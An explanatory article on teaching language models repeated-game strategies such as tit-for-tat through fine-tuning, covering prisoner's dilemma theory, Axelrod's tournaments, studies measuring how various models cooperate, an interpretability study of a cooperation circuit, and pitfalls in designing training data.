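# Teaching language models repeated-game strategies such as tit-for-tat by fine-tuning

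## Repeated games, tit-for-tat and fine-tuning

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, so a move now can change how the other player responds later. A strategy is a rule that picks the next move from the history of play. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. A programmer can write this rule in two lines of code, but a language model has no place to store a rule as such. It turns input text into output text using a very large set of numbers called weights. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights through further training, and a few research groups now use it to shape how models play games of cooperation.

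The standard test case is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which is simple enough that the right move under a given strategy is always clear.

### One round and many

In a prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, the row player's points first, the game looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
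|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (sucker's payoff, 0), and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So defecting is better either way, and two players who both reason like this get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

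Many authors add a second condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives as R ≥ (T+S)/2. It holds here, since R is 3 and (T+S)/2 is 2.5. Without it, two players could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. Anyone who varies the payoffs in a training set should check both conditions.

Repetition changes the incentives because the other player can answer a defection in the next round. But if both players know that round 100 is the last, defection is the better move in round 100, since nothing follows it. Nothing done in round 99 can then affect round 100, so defection is better there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times. Commenting on their draft, John Nash distinguished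 games with a fixed length from open-ended games, where this reasoning doesn't apply. For open-ended games he described an equilibrium in which both players cooperate under the threat of permanent defection.

So most studies leave the end open: after each round the game continues with some probability, written δ here, and the average game lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds. (Some papers give the probability of stopping instead, which is 1−δ.)

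Cooperation is possible in an open-ended game, but not necessarily likely. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium whatever δ is. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated pairs of learners that start from random strategies, try small changes, and keep a change only if it raises their own payoff. When cooperating cost 1 point and gave the other player 2, only about 6% of 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. At least in this setup, self-interested trial and error mostly fails to find the good strategies that exist for the repeated game.

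### Six strategies and their response profiles

A strategy that depends only on the previous round can be described by five probabilities. One is the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the other four are the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. These outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first, so CD means the player cooperated and the other defected. The four probabilities, in that order, make up the response profile.

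| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Generous tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat with a fixed chance q of answering a defection with cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). Its last column looks odd because mutual defection gives both players 1 point, so both switch to cooperation.

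Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. It has to remember whether the other player has ever defected, which a one-round memory can't do, so the table lists the usual one-round version instead. The two play identically as long as nobody makes a mistake, because after the first defection the grim player keeps defecting and every later state is DC or DD. They can differ when the grim player makes a mistake. If it cooperates by accident while punishing and the other player also cooperates, the last-round state is CC, so the one-round version goes back to cooperating while true grim trigger keeps defecting. If it defects by accident against someone who has never defected, true grim trigger goes back to cooperating while the one-round version keeps defecting. A test that shows a model only the last round can't distinguish the two rules.

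Five of the six strategies give the same answer in the first round and after CC, so a long run of mutual cooperation reveals almost nothing about which of them a player is using. The state DC distinguishes the strategies better than any other. Tit-for-tat cooperates there because the other player's last move was C, even though it just earned 5 points by defecting. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both defect.

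### When cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat

Suppose Ann plays against Bob, and Bob follows tit-for-tat. Bob's next move depends only on Ann's last one, so in any round Ann is in one of two situations: Bob is about to cooperate, or Bob is about to defect. She can do no better than to settle on one choice for each. Since Bob starts by cooperating, that leaves three plans. Weighting each future round by the chance that the game gets that far, their expected totals are:

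- cooperate always: $\dfrac{R}{1-\delta}$
- defect always: $T + \dfrac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$
- alternate, defecting first and then cooperating to win Bob back: $\dfrac{T + \delta S}{1-\delta^2}$

Steady cooperation does at least as well as steady defection when $\delta \ge (T-R)/(T-P)$, which is 2/4 for these payoffs. It does at least as well as alternation when $\delta \ge (T-R)/(R-S)$, which is 2/3. Cooperation has to beat both, so the larger number counts:

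$$\delta \ \ge\ \max\left\{\frac{T-R}{T-P},\ \frac{T-R}{R-S}\right\} = \frac{2}{3}$$

This means the average game has to last at least three rounds. The alternating plan, which is easy to overlook, sets this minimum. At δ = 0.6, alternating earns about 7.8 points, compared with 7.5 for always cooperating and 6.5 for always defecting.

The threshold gives a quick check on an experiment's design. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) ran tournaments between language models and classic strategies with stopping probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%. The first two correspond to δ = 0.9 and 0.75, above the threshold. The third corresponds to δ = 0.25, below the threshold, so defecting against tit-for-tat is good play.

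The result concerns how to play against tit-for-tat. It doesn't single out tit-for-tat as the strategy to use, because always cooperate, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift also earn 3 points a round against Bob.

### What Axelrod's tournaments showed

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reviews the rules and scores. Fourteen invited researchers each submitted a program for the first tournament, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Every program played 200 rounds against every other and against a copy of itself, with the payoffs above. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each. Tit-for-tat, the simplest of the submitted programs, came first with an average of 504, ahead of the runner-up's 500. The random program came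 last with 276. The second tournament had 63 programs, written by people who had read the results of the first, and the length of each game was random. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to being nice (it never defects first), retaliatory, forgiving and clear.

Tit-for-tat won on total points by doing fairly well with nearly everyone, but it can at best draw with any single opponent, because it gains 5 points from a defection only after an earlier round in which the opponent defected and it got 0. Rapoport and colleagues show how much its success depended on scoring by total points. Ranked by number of pairings won, tit-for-tat comes last, with none. They also reused the original scores in a two-stage format, in which the 15 programs were split into three groups of five and the group winners went to a final, and calculated the results for all 756,756 ways of forming the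 groups. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11.0% of the time, against 30.0% and 24.8% for two rivals. Both rivals score 600 to 595 against tit-for-tat, which is exactly what a program would get by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. Those 5 points can be enough to win a final among programs that otherwise cooperate throughout.

The tournaments are weak evidence that tit-for-tat is the best strategy in general. It is still a good training target because it prescribes one move in every situation, so a researcher can mark each of a model's answers right or wrong.

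### One mistake, and how much to forgive

Later theoretical work found a more serious problem. Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat and have been cooperating, and then Ann defects by accident. In the next round, Bob copies her defection while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. They keep swapping moves each round, averaging 2.5 points instead of 3, until one of them makes another mistake, which is equally likely to lead to mutual defection or restore cooperation. If mistakes are rare and random, then over a long enough game they spend a quarter of their time both cooperating, a quarter both defecting and half alternating. They average 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose their moves by tossing coins. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* also reports this result. A language model that puts even a small probability on the wrong move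 will eventually have this problem.

After Ann's slip, Bob can retaliate and start the alternation, or let it pass and return to steady cooperation. These options give the same two streams of payoffs as in the last section, so whenever δ is above 2/3, Bob would do better to let the slip pass, even though tit-for-tat requires him to retaliate.

Grim trigger never recovers from a slip, while win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly. After Ann's accidental defection, both players defect once, both dislike the result, and both switch back to cooperation. But win-stay, lose-shift does badly against a player who always defects, because it switches back to cooperation every second round and averages 0.5 points while the defector averages 3. *Automata representation* raises another objection to tit-for-tat, that it can't distinguish another tit-for-tat player from someone who cooperates unconditionally.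 Unconditional cooperators can therefore spread through a population of tit-for-tat players, and defectors can easily exploit them. Researchers still disagreed about whether tit-for-tat was evolutionarily stable when Bendor and Swistak (1995) took up the question in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*.

Generous tit-for-tat keeps the threat and adds some forgiveness. How much can it afford? In a long game, a player who always defects against it collects T in a fraction q of the rounds and P in the rest. A player who alternates gets T in one round, and in the next gets R with probability q and S otherwise. Steady cooperation, worth R per round, has to match both. Solving each condition for q gives the standard rate:

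$$q = \min\left\{1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\} = \min\left\{\frac{1}{3},\ \frac{1}{2}\right\} = \frac{1}{3}$$

So with these payoffs, a player can forgive at most one third of defections before opponents gain by exploiting that forgiveness. At that rate, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. The one-third limit assumes a very long game. With a continuation probability of 0.9, the limit drops to about 0.26, and at the 2/3 threshold it reaches zero. Payne and Alloui-Cros set forgiveness at 10% instead of using the formula. Because the rate varies, a full specification of generous tit-for-tat has to include q.

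### What a language model outputs, and what training changes

A language model takes a text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Ordinary software then picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To have a model play the prisoner's dilemma, an experimenter uses a prompt to explain the payoffs, report what happened in the last round and ask for a move. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) labelled the moves L and R to avoid the loaded words "cooperate" and "defect", and asked for a single letter.

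The model's entry for CD in the response profile is then the probability it assigns to the cooperative letter when the prompt describes the state CD. The model retains nothing between calls, so the prompt has to include any history that the strategy depends on.

Whether a model plays a generous strategy depends partly on temperature, a software setting that controls how closely the choice of token follows the model's probabilities. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. A model that had learned generous tit-for-tat perfectly would assign probability 1/3 to cooperating after an opponent's defection. At temperature zero it would therefore always defect after a defection, and an observer would record plain tit-for-tat.

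Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a new and usually much smaller set of examples. Each step slightly changes the weights so that some outputs become more probable and others less. Because the same weights process every prompt, training on one game can change the model's behaviour in another, for better or worse.

Adjusting all the weights takes a lot of memory, so people with small budgets often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains only pairs of thin matrices, adding the product of each pair to one of the model's large matrices. It does this for some of the large matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a pair of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 matrices holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the additions restores the original model exactly, which is useful for comparing behaviour before and after training.

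The training signal determines how the weights trained by LoRA change, and three kinds are common. Suppose the prompt describes a game in which the model cooperated last round and the other player defected, so tit-for-tat prescribes D.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model on demonstrations. The example pairs the prompt with the answer D, and training raises the probability of D after that prompt.

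**Preference optimisation** trains on pairs of answers. The example contains the prompt and both answers, with D marked as better, and training raises the probability of D relative to C. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the common form, learns from such pairs without first training a separate model to score answers. With only two legal moves, the rejected answer adds no information about the rule, because marking D as right already implies that C is wrong.

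In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, the model produces a move, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring moves more probable. The program could give a point for each move that matches tit-for-tat, or it could use the game's own points as the score, and these can teach different things. If the training partner plays tit-for-tat and the games are long, cooperating every time already earns the maximum, as shown above, so a model could get full reward without ever learning to retaliate.

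### Why train a strategy in, when a prompt could state it

The easiest way to make a language model play tit-for-tat is to write the rule into the prompt. The main reason to fine-tune instead is that small changes in wording shift how models play. Pal and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025, asking each one 50 times for its move in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. When they repeated the experiment with one sentence added to the prompt, "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" turned all five into near-constant defectors, and "Be a saint" turned four of the five into unconditional cooperators.

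I don't think those two results count for much by themselves, since a model that defects when told to exploit is following instructions.

The instruction "Play like a pro" is more informative because it names no goal. Adding it to the prompt took Meta's Llama 3.3 from cooperating 49 times out of 50 after DC to never cooperating, which changed its strategy from something like generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger. Replacing "several rounds" with an explicit 1% chance of stopping after each round had the same effect on Llama. Pal and colleagues also describe work by Huynh and co-authors in which the strategy models appeared to follow depended heavily on whether the prompt was in English or Vietnamese.

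None of the nine added sentences stated a rule like tit-for-tat, so the experiment doesn't show how faithfully a model would follow such a rule if the prompt included one. The weakness of prompts also doesn't show that fine-tuning is more robust, because a sentence that can switch a model from one strategy to another before fine-tuning might also do so afterward.

The other reason to fine-tune is that the training may carry over to new games, whereas a prompt such as "copy the other player's last move" covers only the game it was written for. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, whose work Pal and colleagues summarise, fine-tuned a small model by reinforcement learning on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with rewards based on moral principles. They tested whether the training could displace selfish strategies and carry over to other social dilemmas, and considered the approach promising. Pal and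 colleagues start from the concern that language models increasingly support decisions that affect other people, and nobody can write a prompt in advance for every situation that arises in such use.

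## Measuring which strategy a model plays

The experimenter needs to run the same test before and after fine-tuning and compare adherence, the share of decisions in which the model makes the move that the intended strategy prescribes, with a separate figure for each possible outcome of the previous round. The experimenter first writes game histories that end in each outcome and records how often the model cooperates next. Then the model plays whole games against a fixed set of opponents.

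### Testing with written histories

Ordinary play reaches some states too rarely to test them, since two players who cooperate from the start never leave CC. In their main experiment, Pal and colleagues therefore asked the model for each decision directly instead of having it play games. They used 50 answers per decision to estimate the first-round probability and the whole response profile.

Anyone who can run the model's weights can read the probabilities directly, without asking repeatedly. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, divide the probability of each action word by the sum of the two. If a model assigns 0.60 to the cooperative answer, 0.20 to the other action and 0.20 to everything else, its probability of cooperating is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. It is also useful to record the remaining 0.20, because a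 model that often answers with something other than a legal move can't finish a game.

A test of tit-for-tat should include histories in which the opponent's last move differs from their most common one. If the opponent made the same move in every earlier round, a model that copies the opponent's most common move would pass as tit-for-tat. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used uniform histories of this kind, 5 to 24 rounds long, for a different purpose, and they point out that their results don't show whether the model tracks mixed histories.

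Tit-for-tat ignores everything before the last round, so a model that follows it should give the same answer whatever happened earlier. Pal and colleagues ran a second version of their test that described the last two rounds instead of one. Claude Sonnet 4 had cooperated every time after CC in the one-round test, but in this version it defected after CC if the other player had exploited it in the round before that. Tests should also present DC with two kinds of history, one in which the model's defection was retaliation and one in which it was unprovoked, since tit-for-tat prescribes cooperation after both.

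A model's preference for one letter can also look like a strategy. In Pal and colleagues' prompt, L always meant cooperation, so a general preference for L would raise every entry in the profile. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, drew the labels at random from six neutral letter pairs and varied their order in the prompt.

### Why an overall cooperation rate is not enough

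In the second part of the test, the model plays real games, where its own mistakes become part of the history. The opponents should follow fixed rules so every model faces the same behaviour. The table shows how many rounds out of ten a player would cooperate in if it followed each strategy without error. The "defect once" opponent defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. Generous tit-for-tat forgives one third of defections here, and its figures are averages.

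| Player's strategy | vs. always cooperate | vs. tit-for-tat | vs. always defect | vs. defect once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 10 | 10 | 4 | 9.3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against the two cooperative opponents, five of the six strategies look identical. If a model plays only against copies of itself or other cooperative models, researchers can't tell whether it is playing tit-for-tat or cooperating unconditionally. Averaging the cooperation rate over a wider set of opponents doesn't help much either. Tit-for-tat cooperates in 30 of the 40 rounds in its row, but a player that ignores the history and cooperates at random 75% of the time would average the same number.

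When Pal and colleagues had their five models play one another for at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round, although the models had shown five different response profiles when questioned directly.

The two opponents on the right distinguish the strategies. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) used both, along with an unconditional cooperator. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, all cooperated with the unconditional cooperator in all ten rounds. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 also cooperated in all ten rounds against the player that always defects. GPT-4 cooperated only once against that player, and only once against the player that defects once. Its results therefore match the row for grim trigger, while those of the other two models match unconditional cooperation.

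### How many trials

Suppose a model's true adherence in some state is 95%, and the experimenter estimates it from n independent trials. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200}} \approx 0.015$$

for 200 trials, or about 1.5 percentage points. The estimate will usually land between 92% and 98%. That is enough to show that a model has broadly learned the rule, but it barely separates 95% from 90%, because with 200 trials each the difference between two such models has a standard error of 2.6 points. Testing the first round and all four states at this precision takes 1,000 decisions per model.

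The uncertainty is larger with 50 trials. In Pal and colleagues' data, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 13 of 50 trials after CD, a rate of 26% with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Even a model that cooperated in all 50 trials could have a true cooperation rate of 94%.

The formula assumes independent trials, but at temperature zero the same prompt gives essentially the same answer every time, so asking it 200 times adds nothing. Pal and colleagues chose settings that make outputs relatively deterministic, and some of their perfect scores may partly reflect that. It is better to use 200 prompts that differ in their labels, earlier rounds and wording. Reading the probabilities directly from the model removes sampling noise but not the variation between prompts.

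The rounds within a game aren't independent, because one early defection affects every round after it. So Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat each 50-round game as one observation and report the spread over 10 or 15 games.

### What a 5% error rate does over a game

An adherence of 95% sounds high, but errors accumulate when two imperfect players respond to each other. Take two copies of a model that follows tit-for-tat and makes the wrong move 5% of the time. Let $x_t$ be the probability that a given copy cooperates in round t. In the first round it is 0.95. In any later round, the copy cooperates either because the other one cooperated and it copied correctly, or because the other one defected and it copied wrongly:

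$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + 0.05\,(1-x_t) = 0.05 + 0.9\,x_t$$

The cooperation rate is 95% in round 1, 90.5% in round 2, 86% in round 3 and 67% in round 10. It follows $x_t = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(0.9)^t$, so it drifts toward 50%. Cutting the error rate to 1% slows the drift, but cooperation still falls to 91% by round 10 and 57% by round 100.

Over ten rounds, two copies of tit-for-tat with a 5% error rate cooperate 79% of the time on average. Two unconditional cooperators with the same error rate would cooperate 95% of the time. Ranking models by how often they cooperate in self-play would therefore place an unconditional cooperator above a model that has learned tit-for-tat.

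The same recursion covers any player whose move depends only on the other's last move. Write r for the probability of cooperating after a cooperation and f for the probability of cooperating after a defection. Then

$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t + f\,(1-x_t), \qquad x_\infty = \frac{f}{f + (1-r)}$$

The long-run level of cooperation depends on how often a player forgives compared with how often it fails to return cooperation. All four pairs in the next table start at 95% cooperation.

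| Behaviour of both copies | r | f | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors after cooperations and defections | 0.95 | 0.05 | 67% | 50% |
| Errors only after cooperations | 0.95 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Errors only after defections | 1 | 0.05 | 97% | 100% |
| Forgives one third of defections | 0.95 | 1/3 | 87% | 87% |

Generous tit-for-tat settles near 87% cooperation even though it fails to return 5% of cooperations. The two middle rows show why adherence should be reported by state. If the test contains equal numbers of trials after cooperations and after defections, both models score 97.5% overall, yet one pair ends in permanent defection and the other in full cooperation. The outcomes differ because defecting after the other player cooperates starts a conflict, while cooperating after a defection can end one.

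A pooled figure can also be misleading. If 90% of the test decisions follow mutual cooperation (CC), an unconditional cooperator gets at least 90% adherence to tit-for-tat.

### Identifying a strategy from finished games

Sometimes a researcher has only the record of completed games and can't question the model further. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to identify the strategy from the sequence of moves. For training data, they simulated games between players following four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift), with either no errors or random errors on 5% of moves. An LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time, handled the errors best and named the right strategy about 94% of the time.

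The classifier gives each player in a real game a probability for each of the four strategies. Huynh and colleagues kept only the cases where one strategy had a probability above 0.9, and set the rest aside for separate analysis as possible signs of behaviour outside these four. Their percentages therefore describe only the play that resembled one of the four strategies, not all play in the games.

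The cut-off doesn't reliably catch unfamiliar strategies, because the classifier isn't trained to give low confidence to rules it has never seen. It has no class for grim trigger, for example. Pal and colleagues found that GPT-4o played exactly the one-round version of grim trigger, while Huynh and colleagues found that its most common strategy was win-stay, lose-shift, at 34.1%. These two rules differ only after both players defect (DD). GPT-4o may really have played differently in the two studies, since the prompts were different, but without a class for grim trigger, the classifier's results can't show whether it did.

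Short cooperative games are also hard to classify, because ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit three of the four classes equally well. To handle this, Huynh and colleagues added rules that attach every label consistent with the moves. They report tit-for-tat as Mistral Large's most common strategy, at 29.9%, but some of that share comes from games that also fit other strategies. In the default setup of their game framework, each player is also told to be cooperative or selfish, so the percentages may partly reflect those instructions.

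In a fine-tuning project, researchers know the intended rule and can query the model, so they can test its strategy more directly with written game histories than with a classifier. A classifier is mainly useful for analyzing old logs or looking for an unexpected strategy after training.

### What untrained models play

According to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, *Nicer Than Humans*, a 2024 paper by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, found that Llama and GPT models cooperated more than people typically do and forgave readily. Later studies report much more varied results.

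Akata and colleagues had language models play games with a stated length of ten rounds. Each player earned 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector earned 10 and the other earned 0. GPT-4 did not return to cooperation after a single defection by the other player, and this held under most changes of labels, option order and cover story. When told that the other player would defect once and cooperate otherwise, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earns the most points against such a player. Its continued defection therefore need not come from mispredicting the other player, and it isn't clearly a mistake in a game of known length.

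Pal and colleagues' direct questions give the most complete profiles. These are the numbers of cooperative answers out of 50 for four of their five models, with the usual payoffs and "several rounds" as the only information about length:

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
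| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

GPT-5 cooperated about half the time after DC (27 times). None of the five models played tit-for-tat. Claude came closest, always making the same move except after DD, where tit-for-tat defects and Claude always cooperated. Pal and colleagues call that strategy Forgiver. They describe Llama's strategy as a version of generous tit-for-tat, but generous tit-for-tat forgives at the same rate after CD and DD. Llama's rates were 26% and 56%, a gap that sampling error doesn't easily explain.

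The profiles also depend on how the prompt describes the game. GPT-4o moved away from grim trigger toward win-stay, lose-shift when the prompt mentioned a stopping probability. Claude's answers stayed the same at every stopping probability from 1% to 50%. When the prompt gave an exact length of ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, which raises a player's payoff with no risk of retaliation.

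Affonso's much broader comparison tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The models saw the full history and knew the number of rounds, usually ten. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It changed so much between successive models from the same developer that a baseline measured on one version is a poor guide to the next. Cooperation fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 56.8% (Gemini 3) in Google's Flash models.

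More relevant here are the cooperation rates after the other player's last move:

| Model | After a cooperation | After a defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso describes the Claude models as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders, consistent with grim trigger, because the Gemini 3 models almost never cooperate after a defection. The cooperation rates don't support that distinction, because tit-for-tat never cooperates directly after a defection either. A grudge-holder would keep defecting after the opponent returned to cooperation, but these rates don't separate those rounds from steady mutual cooperation. The differences between the models are also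 small. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro differ by 1.7 points after a defection, with a standard error of about 2 points even if every round is treated as independent.

Affonso also suggests that the Claude models' forgiveness rates, between 4% and 9%, prevent permanent mutual defection after one lapse. This looks optimistic, because under the recursion two copies with r = 0.928 and f = 0.045 would drift toward 38% cooperation. This figure is rough because the rates pool ten different games and include final rounds, where models behave differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. Such a model could follow tit-for-tat for nine rounds and depart from it in the last, so a test that tells the model how many rounds there are needs some final-round prompts.

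The two studies got very different results for Llama 3.3 70B, which returned cooperation nearly every time in one and about one time in seven in the other. Affonso pooled several kinds of game, showed the model the whole history, stated the game's length and randomised the labels, while Pal and colleagues did none of these in their main test. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and neither study isolates the cause.

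*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, both as single-shot games and with arrangements that make cooperation rational, such as repetition with an uncertain end. All the models defected throughout the single-shot games. Repetition produced cooperation, but binding contracts and third-party mediators worked better, and cooperation under repetition deteriorated drastically when the co-players varied. A fine-tuned model that cooperates well with its training partner may likewise cooperate less with other partners, which is another reason to test against several opponents.

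Very little of this evidence concerns models small enough to fine-tune cheaply. Ministral 14B, the smallest model of stated size in Affonso's comparison, responded only loosely to the other player's move. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied the other small model, Llama-3-8B, in detail. In self-play on a game labelled "Prisoner's Dilemma", it cooperated in 2% of rounds. When they presented the same payoffs as an unnamed decision task, it cooperated in 51%, with large differences between runs. Doubling each payoff and adding one, which leaves the incentives unchanged, raised cooperation to 100%. A claim that training raised this model's cooperation rate would therefore mean little without the exact prompt used to measure the rate before training.

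### A circuit that favours cooperation

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked inside the models for the source of such behaviour. On the named game, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of self-play when the prompt asked for a move without reasoning. This cooperation was conditional, since each of the three ended up defecting almost all the time when paired with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which defects.

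A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. The logit lens converts the numbers after any layer into word probabilities, as if the model stopped there. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, "Defect" is more probable than "Cooperate" through layer 23. The probability of "Cooperate" then rises to 0.95 at layer 30 and falls to 0.39 at the final layer. In Llama-3-70B, it rises similarly late, to 0.97, but ends at 0.82. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the rise a cooperative override.

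Researchers found a direction in the 8B model's activations associated with cooperation. To test whether it affects the decision, they fixed the component along that direction at chosen values, at one layer and one position in the text. As they raised the value, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 0.925, and the model continued to write normal text. This is good evidence that the direction can control the choice between the two words in this model.

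These results have substantial limits, most of which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report. They ran the interventions only on the 8B model, using prompts without the chat formatting of the games. When they used fresh prompts to find the direction again, they got a nearly unrelated one, and fixing values along it had almost no effect. Both the late rise and the large models' constant cooperation disappeared when they replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". On six randomly generated dilemmas with those neutral labels, the three large models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

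The paper contradicts its own results when it says that the final readouts of three models, 0.39, 0.82 and 0.59, rank them in the same order as their play when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Llama-3-70B, which has the highest readout, defected in almost every round under that prompt. The paper measures distance from mutual defection, so the 70B model's distance of zero means mutual defection, but this passage treats it as full cooperation. The readouts may still tell us about the models' immediate answers, but they don't predict what the models do after reasoning.

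A fine-tuned model tested only with the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" may be responding to those words instead of to what happened in the last round. Testing it on the same histories with neutral labels will show whether it is.

### The baseline that training has to beat

Prompting alone can greatly change how these models play. Akata and colleagues got GPT-4 to cooperate again after a defection just by telling it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. When asked to reason step by step, Llama-3-70B went from cooperating in every round to defecting in nearly all of them. Huynh and colleagues told models to be selfish in a three-player game about contributing to a common pool, and contributions fell to 2% or less in all three models they tested.

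Prompts that encourage kindness also tend to stop models from retaliating. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" turned Claude and GPT-4o into unconditional cooperators. Under all four cooperative prompts they tried, every model always cooperated after both players had defected, where tit-for-tat defects. These prompts change how much a model cooperates, but they don't make it copy the other player's last move.

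None of these prompts states tit-for-tat itself, so a fair experiment needs at least three conditions that start from the same model and use the same histories and opponents: the untrained model with a plain prompt, the untrained model with the rule written into the prompt, and the fine-tuned model with the plain prompt. Without the second condition, researchers could attribute to training gains that one sentence in the prompt might have produced. If the untrained model already follows the written rule 99% of the time in every state, training can add almost nothing on this test, and only robustness to rewording or success in new games could justify it.

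## Designing the training data

The simplest way to build a training set is to have a program play tit-for-tat against a few opponents and save each decision as an example. A model trained on this set can learn a different rule even though every answer is correct, because correct play reaches some situations often and never reaches others.

### How correct games teach the wrong rule

Suppose the tit-for-tat program plays ten rounds each against always cooperate, tit-for-tat and always defect. Each game has nine decisions after the first round, for 27 in total. The two cooperative opponents produce 18 decisions after CC. Always defect produces one decision after CD, in round two, and then eight after DD. No decision follows DC, because tit-for-tat defects only against always defect, which never cooperates.

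The table shows how many of the 27 answers each rule would get right, and how accurate it would be if the four last-round states were equally common.

| Rule | Right answers out of 27 | With equal states |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 27 | 100% |
| Grim trigger (one-round version) | 27 | 75% |
| Repeat own last move | 26 | 50% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 19 | 50% |
| Always cooperate | 18 | 50% |

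Tit-for-tat and grim trigger fit the training data equally well because they differ only after a round in which the player defects and the opponent cooperates, and the data contains no such round. More games against the same three opponents wouldn't help, because no number of them would produce one.

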